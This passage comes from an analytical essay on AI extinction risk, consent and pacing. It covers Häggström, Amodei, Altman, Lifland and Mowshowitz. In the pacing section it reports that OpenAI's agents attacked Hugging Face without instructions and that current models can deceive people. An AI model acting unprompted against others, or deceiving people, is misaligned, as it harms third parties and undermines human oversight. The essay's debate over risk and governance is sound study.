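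Häggström instead proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks this is necessary even if AI never kills anyone, because success would still transform work and most other parts of life. He wrote in 2025 that no such election had taken place. Aaronson had objected two years earlier by asking who gave anyone the right to release the printing press, electricity or cars. A reader of Häggström's newsletter also pointed out that people made most historic decisions without a vote, but thought it was still worth trying to do better this time. The comparison with earlier inventions is weak, because none of them threatened to kill everyone, including people who never used them.

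An election would leave several problems unsolved. Most leading AI companies are American, but only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and later generations cannot vote at all. A majority might also accept a risk that a large minority thinks nobody should take. If each voter named a Faust parameter and the government adopted the middle value, nearly half would face a higher risk than they had accepted. Pettigrew's principle, which gives extra weight to cautious people, would set a lower limit, but someone would still have to decide how much lower.

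### The odds that AI leaders have stated

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with a public warning about extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe, and sometimes much higher odds. The table compares several stated probabilities. Elon Musk's figure and the second figure for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, come from the newsletter post *On AI Doom*. Häggström reports Amodei's first figure. The last column shows how much better success would have to make the future for the gamble to break even, assuming that refusing is safe and that the bad outcome is as bad as extinction.

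| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Probability | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2023 | The AI race plays a central part in extinction | about 2% | 2% |
| Amodei, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 10–25% | 11–33% |
| Amodei, in *On AI Doom* | A "really, really bad outcome" | 25% | 33% |
| Musk | Human extinction | 20% | 25% |

These estimates are personal judgements about different outcomes, so they don't show whether Musk is more worried than Amodei. But all except Aaronson's own are far above his limit. They are also above the 4.9% risk that Jones's planner would accept for 10% growth when γ is 2, although the planner would accept 29% if AI also halved the death rate.

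Someone can state that a risk is high without finding it acceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that developers and governments can change the odds, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is a fair objection to treating a 25% risk as fixed, so that humanity can only accept or refuse it. But at some point a company must decide whether the remaining risk is small enough.

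Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race towards superintelligence. The polls don't show what risk these people would accept. A person with a Faust parameter of 5% would want to slow down if they thought the risk was 10%, and so would a person who would accept no risk. A useful survey would have to ask people for the highest risk they would accept, and tell them what AI would bring, how dangerous the world would be without it, and whether waiting would make it safer. The wording would also affect the answers, as it did in the vaccination experiments.

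### What each side says delay would cost

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

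Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about the dangers of later ones was, he wrote, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, the option value of waiting was low in 2023 and is now high.

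He also thinks delay does harm. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die every year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would be worthwhile on a person-affecting view if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. The same holds if AI would let people live for 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, because extinction would take those years from everyone. Bostrom's simplified death rate of 2.5% a year would raise the threshold to 2.5 points. The real loss from a delay is probably smaller, because AI could not save everyone at once, and doctors and scientists could keep using existing models in the meantime.

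The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed in September that the industry needed to slow down. In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that they still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The benefits they listed were scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments and national security, including defence against cyberattacks. Some of these could reduce other dangers, as Aaronson hoped.

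Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In his view, delay meant losing to China. Alberto also reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump's administration nonetheless set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord with the leading companies recommended steps similar to the independent evaluators that Amodei wanted inside each company.

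### Rivals and the length of the delay

Amodei shares some of Trump's concern. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The extra year or two he asked for in September could therefore use up the whole lead. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft while seeking agreement on safety.

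Whether to slow down then depends on how likely a rival is to overtake and how much more dangerous its AI would be. Suppose the leader's AI carries a 10% risk of extinction at full speed and 5% after a delay, while the AI of a rival that overtook during the delay would carry a 20% risk. If q is the chance of being overtaken, the total risk after a delay is 5% + 15% × q, so the delay is safer if q is below a third. If the rival's victory would also destroy a tenth of the future's value even when humanity survived, q must be below about 22%. Häggström doubts that the danger from rivals is so great, because Chinese leaders are no more eager than American ones to destroy the world. Compton's fear of a German bomb also shows that a rival can be overestimated.

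In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is too short to allow this. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. He and Dario Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and neither can prove his estimate.

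The companies have voluntarily delayed some work. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

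Lifland's group estimated the effects of these measures with a model of AI progress. In the model, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. If companies kept to the 14-day wait throughout, they would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, but even the longest delay is less than half the extra year Amodei hoped for. The six-week delay may still be useful, since its purpose was to improve the AI model's alignment and protect it from theft.

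### Who would set the limit

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should decide. Altman says that society must choose how much smarter than people AI may become. Yet the plan he published with Brockman relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. The plan also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if they didn't. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence partly by its perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts text. Its chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

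Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough. He wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, to cover dangers that arise before release. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, though he expects these decisions to involve disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He trusts governments more than companies to weigh the risks and benefits of the companies' own products. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, so it has a strong financial reason to keep building.

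In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei's strategy is to stay among the leaders and show other companies that responsible practices can succeed, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate. Legal liability would not deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause, but that liability alone is not enough.

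Giving the decision to elected leaders would not necessarily make it more cautious. In September 2026, the heads of the two leading American AI companies asked for a slower pace, and President Trump refused. Häggström could reply that Trump's election was not about AI risk. But an election that was about AI risk could also favor going faster, if voters feared China more than AI or hoped for cures within their lifetimes.
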